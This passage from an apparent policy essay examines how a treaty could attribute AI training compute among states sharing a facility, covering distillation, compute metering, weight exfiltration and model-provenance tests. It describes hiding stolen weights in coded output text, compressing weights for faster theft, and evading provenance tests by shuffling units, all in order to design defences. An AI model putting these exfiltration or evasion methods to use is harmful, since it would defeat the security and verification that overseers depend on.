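The argument for attributing no compute to a member that only has access to the facility's model was that someone else can end that access. This argument doesn't apply to a student model that a member trains on the facility model's answers. If H cuts B off, B keeps its student and can run it for as long as it likes. Distillation therefore lets a member turn access that others can withdraw into weights it controls, though the student will usually be weaker than the teacher.

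Deducting quota for all access would still be a poor remedy, because D might use the model only to translate documents and answer citizens' questions, yet lose quota because B was training students. It seems better to exempt ordinary use and require members to declare any model they train on the facility's answers. A declared student would use quota equal to its own compute and perhaps a modest share of the teacher's. For an undeclared student, the treaty could count all 1.5 units against the member's quota as a penalty, spread over several years if necessary, provided inspectors could reliably test a model's ancestry.

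The facility could look for distillation itself. Anthropic identifies it partly by the pattern of requests, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from coordinated accounts, all directed at one narrow skill. Anonymous query tokens would stop H from refusing service only to D, but they would also stop the facility from seeing that the prompts all came from D. The members would have to decide which worried them more, selective refusal by the host or distillation by another member.

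The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from them. A company can do this to a fraudulent customer. But in a shared facility, a partner's health ministry could unknowingly get deliberately worse answers because of a false alarm, and few governments would join on those terms.

The right size for the teacher's share depends on who is correct in the dispute over Chinese progress. If the agencies are right, 0.05 units of training could give B much of what it would get from a copy, and counting only new compute would leave a large gap in the quotas. If students mostly reflect their developers' own work, the gap is small. Either way, B needs chips and quota to train the student. In discussing export controls, Anthropic similarly argues that a shortage of advanced chips limits distillation as well as ordinary training.

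The share should also depend on who else can query the teacher. If the facility sells access to every state on equal terms, or if a commercial model of similar quality is available to all, distillation gives members no special advantage, and there is little reason to attribute any of the teacher's compute to them. Attributing a share makes most sense when only members can use the teacher, because states outside the facility gave up part of their own quotas for the reserve that trained it.

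## Checking who holds the weights

Each attribution rule needs different evidence. Under the location rule, inspectors only have to measure the training that a state's chips perform. The operator rule also requires job records, and the funding rule requires contracts and budgets. The control rule requires the same measurement as the location rule, but inspectors must also find out who can run or copy the finished model. Someone could copy the model's one-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes.

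With two ledgers, a mistake in measuring compute can let the total exceed the global cap, while a mistake about who has the weights only affects how the total is divided among the states.

### Metering the training job

Cloud providers already record chip-hours, network links and power use for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that, in cooperative conditions, software trained on such measurements has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the job.

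Tamper-proof counters inside the chips would be better. H100s already have counters that track their operations, but engineers built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. The same paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and that these would take another four years to spread. Experts disagree about whether rival states could ever rely on such hardware, with estimates in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

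A pooled facility could start with simpler methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre logs every job and inspectors rerun some of them on computers that all parties trust. The data centre then has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. The facility in the example would need very complete logs. Its 100,000 H100s can perform about 31 units a year, so if the logs didn't account for 5% of that compute, the chips could have trained a second 1.5-unit model.

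Harack and colleagues think compliance with rules for data-centre computations can't be verified today, but expect that five years of serious effort would change that. Verification is easier for members of a shared facility than for rivals inspecting each other, because the members' own staff work in the building. But even a perfect meter would only show that the run used 1.5 units, not whether an engineer from A took a copy of the weights.

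### Limits on outgoing data

If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief can't have taken more than 10 gigabytes through its network. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives this reasoning for limiting outgoing data. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the weights of the most advanced models. The weights stay in an isolated "enclave" within one building, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Larger transfers travel on encrypted physical media, and critical operations need two people's approval.

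The standard is for the fifth and highest level of the security scale Belfield uses. It assumes an attacker with about 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, so there are no results yet from a working site.

Thiergart and colleagues point out that a limit on outgoing data works only if the model is much larger than the answers that have to leave. A busy shared facility would not meet this condition. If it sent out 2.5 billion two-kilobyte answers a day, they would total five terabytes, five times the size of the model. Someone who controlled the servers could hide the weights in these answers by choosing words according to a code.

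*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for detecting such codes. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the server can record the starting value used to generate the random numbers. A separate, trusted computer can then repeat the calculation and flag tokens that the model was very unlikely to choose. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, so a thief could still hide a little data. In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited this hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

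The pooled facility would gain less time because it sends out so much text. If 0.5% of its five terabytes a day could still carry hidden data, a thief would get 25 gigabytes a day and the whole model in 40 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also cites preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress weights to about one bit each and repair the damage with further training. A trillion weights would then take up 125 gigabytes, which a thief could extract in five days. Text compresses far more than weights do, so the facility could also compress its answers and set a lower limit on the data it sends out.

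The delay is valuable even if the theft eventually succeeds, because at the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, anyone could match the 1.5-unit model with about 0.8 units after 200 days. But the other members, rather than H, should run the computer that checks the answers. Guards also still have to stop people from walking out with a drive.

### Keys, registers and marks

In Shamir's method of splitting a key, someone eventually has to reassemble the key on one machine. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, avoids this with a newer kind of cryptography. Any t of N participants can decrypt something together, but t − 1 of them learn nothing, and nobody ever assembles the secret key, even when the participants create it. The participants can also convert encrypted data so that only one chosen recipient can read it. If members had to sign each request,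 the facility would have a dated record of who agreed to every release of weights.

Split keys protect only the encrypted file. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that makes stolen weights useless without the key, but it assumes that the service storing the keys is trustworthy. The chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Thiergart and colleagues report that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, protection of the memory that holds the decrypted weights still depends on the server's main processor, and that manufacturers don't promise protection against physical attacks. H would have the best opportunity for a physical attack because it has the building. The signatures can therefore prove who approved the official copies, but not that nobody read the weights from a running machine.

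A register would list every declared copy with its holder, location and hash (a short number calculated from the file). Inspectors could recalculate the hash to confirm that a declared file is the registered one. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so holders would have to register new versions.

The facility could also plant a different mark in each copy, so a stray file could be traced to the member that received it. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), planted marks survived a reduction in the weights' numerical precision, and most survived fine-tuning on two public data sets. Members who compared their copies might still find and remove the marks. A register contains only what governments choose to declare, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared copies.

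### Inspecting national data centres

At declared sites, inspectors can count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave, but they need more information to find out which model is running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a secure processor next to each chip that could save snapshots of the chip's memory for comparison with the declared job. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips.

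Undeclared sites are harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in their estimate, researchers at Epoch AI have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They attribute another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

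Even when the owner of some chips is known, their location may not be. Epoch AI has located the sites of only 15% of all the chips, though it looked only for large sites. New chips should be easier to follow, because a treaty could require tracking them from production onwards.

### Testing whether one model descends from another

Suppose inspectors find an unregistered model in B's data centre, and B says it trained the model from scratch. If the inspectors can examine the weights, they can compare them with another model's using a test from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order doesn't affect the model's answers. Similar units in two separately trained models would therefore share positions only by chance. If the most similar units do share positions, one model almost certainly descends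 from the other, or both have a common ancestor.

The test found the relationship even when a model was trained further on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the original amount. B could defeat the test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that compares two sets of weights that B would have to shuffle in the same way to keep the model working. This test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch.

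The second test gave p-values as low as 0.027 for two models trained separately on the same data. The p-value is roughly the chance that unrelated models would match this closely. One value that low among several is unsurprising, but a treaty should require a far smaller one to support an accusation. The related pairs would easily meet that threshold, since their p-values were practically zero.

B might refuse to hand over a complete model, but *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) needs only 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from a model of about 15 gigabytes. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst possible error, so their program gives no verdict in doubtful cases. It found no match for a model whose developers had increased the number of layers from 32 to 48. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares internal patterns connected with refusing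 requests. All the derived models in its main test belonged to one of six known families, which made the task easier than a real investigation.

Other tests only need to query the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They check whether the agreement is higher than with unrelated models.

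*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on models memorizing recent training data slightly better than older data. If the facility shuffled its data and recorded the order, it can check whether B's model has memorized the later texts better than the earlier ones. An unrelated model would show this pattern only by chance, so the facility can calculate the risk of a false alarm exactly. The test would suit a pooled facility well, because all members could inspect the record.

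Distillation is much harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues count a student model as independent of its teacher, and Bin Adil and Aamir say no test of weights can detect distillation. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a student with an earlier version of itself. If the student was trained on a teacher's answers, the probability it gives those answers should have risen more than the probability it gives other possible teachers' answers.

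| Test | What inspectors need | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 21 models, forming 210 pairs | Found all 69 related pairs |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs | Found all 13 parents, no false alarms |
| *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* | The model's internal activity | 76 derived models from 6 families | Matched all 76 to the right family |
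| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers | More than 600 models | 90–95% of reported matches were right; found 80–90% of derived models |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Token probabilities and the order of the training data | More than 40 fine-tuned models | p-value of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases |
| Rawat and colleagues | Token probabilities and an earlier version of the student | 19 distilled students, with the true teacher included or left out | 83% correct for new students, 61% for new teachers |

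Perfect scores in small tests can mislead. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (2026) notes that its own result, zero false alarms in ten models, is compatible with a true rate of almost 26%. The same calculation for zero false alarms in 107 pairs gives an upper limit of 2.8%, but it assumes the pairs were independent, and many of them shared a model.

Few of these experiments involved a determined cheat. Nikolić and colleagues do not address deliberate evasion, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that extensive fine-tuning weakened some tests based on weights, though not the paper's own. The models also had far fewer than a trillion weights. For a lightly altered copy, the tests still seem good enough to justify a charge, especially if a test of the weights and a test of the training order agree.

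The distillation test isn't good enough for that. When Rawat and colleagues tried it on teachers it had not been calibrated for, it raised 5 false alarms in 19 cases. It raised none with teachers it had been calibrated for, and the facility could calibrate it by training some students itself. Even with calibration, it missed 6 of the 19 students, all taught by a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. The test also requires B to supply an honest earlier version of its model. A positive result could justify examining B's training records, but the 1.5-unit penalty for an undeclared student should depend on what inspectors find in them.

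### Proving that no copy exists

All these tests require a model to examine. No inspection can prove that B doesn't have a hidden copy, because an encrypted drive in a ministry safe looks like any other drive. For the same reason, B can't prove that it has deleted its last copy. Suppose the other members think there is a 20% chance that B has a copy, and an inspection would find such a copy 30% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the probability falls only to about 15%.

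Supporters of the control rule can reply that inspectors don't need to search the world for copies if they monitor the facility where the weights are first produced. This argument is good when the model is never supposed to leave that facility, because the facility has a limited number of doors and network links, and members can post their own people at all of them. But the monitoring has to work from the start of training, and if it misses even one copy leaving, inspectors can no longer be sure who holds the weights.

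Once the facility has exported a plain copy, the argument is much weaker, because A could copy its file for another government inside a building where the facility has no staff. The registered charge on A would still be right, but the other government would be charged nothing.

Although chips are easier to find than files, a stolen model could be useful on only a few chips. The model trained on 100,000 H100s can fit on 16. At the rate assumed earlier for the facility, those 16 could answer about 400,000 queries a day, which could be enough for an intelligence service or a group of hackers. They would use about 16 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect.

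Larger uses need more chips, but satellites alone might miss those too. A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could answer almost as many queries as D's whole share of the pooled facility allows. Inspectors would need to track chips from the factory and account for the millions already in use. B could also run the model in a declared data centre alongside its permitted work, unless inspectors can tell which model is running.

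The argument from scale therefore holds for a government that wants to use the model throughout its economy. It fails for espionage and cyberattacks, which may be what its rivals fear most. For those uses, the treaty has to rely on stopping the copy from leaving.

### Who gains from missed copies

If A secretly copies the facility's model, the 1.5 units are still charged to the reserve. If A had openly taken a copy, it would have given up 0.75 units under the split that includes the reserve, and the facility could have used those units to train something else. A therefore gains at the expense of the other members.

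The threat of a charge may not deter A from keeping a secret copy. If a state caught with one is charged the full 1.5 units, as a thief would be, and the chance of being caught is d, then A's expected charge is 1.5d units. That is less than the 0.75 units it would be charged for an open copy whenever d is below 50%. The threshold is 33% for B and 20% for D, because smaller members are charged less for an open copy. Large members therefore have the most to gain from cheating, and they are also likely to have more engineers at the facility and more chips at home.

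With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for A would have to be 7.5 units, almost four years of its quota. Losing access to the facility would probably worry A more.

A false sale is another way to avoid the charge. If A secretly keeps a backup of a model it sells to B, B bears the charge for the whole run instead of a third of it. B might agree to this for money. Hidden distillation avoids less of the charge. If a student model is charged for a tenth of its teacher's compute, B avoids 0.15 units by denying where its training data came from, but the meters in its data centre still record the student's training.

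None of these tricks would change a charge under the location rule, which is an advantage. But A wouldn't need tricks under that rule, because it could take a copy openly. Under the control rule, it at least has to keep the copy secret, which limits how many people can use it. If the purpose of the quotas is to limit what each state can do with AI, an imperfectly enforced control rule still seems better than a well-enforced rule that ignores the weights.

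### A default charge

The treaty could also set a default for who the compute is attributed to when nobody can show where the weights have been. During training, the operator is the natural choice, because its engineers can most easily copy the unfinished model. After the facility has sealed the weights, the host is a better choice, because it has authority over the building. If a contractor from A runs the facility throughout, the compute should be attributed to A by default in both periods.

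The charge would move from the reserve to that state's quota, and the reserve would get back whatever the state gave up, so the total would still add up. The default would take 1.5 of A's 2 units. Both A and H would therefore have a strong reason to keep the monitoring equipment working.

A recorded event, such as a broken seal or a gap in the record of outgoing data, should trigger the default. If suspicion were enough, A's rivals could use up its quota by accusing it. The permitted gap would have to be short, because a copy of the weights compressed to 125 gigabytes can be sent in 100 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Ordinary equipment failures last longer than that, so two members should keep separate records, and a gap should trigger the default only if it appears in both at the same time.

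B and D would gain from such a gap, because the facility could use the refunded units to train another model for them. One of them might even cause the gap. If H can prove that another member's staff were responsible, that member should bear the charge instead. Even so, H would be taking a risk for the others and would probably ask for payment, as it would under the location rule.

A default charge would mainly prevent careless or deliberately incomplete records. It would do nothing about weights copied out without a trace. If the records had gaps every few weeks, most runs would be charged to the host or the operator by default, not according to who controls the weights.
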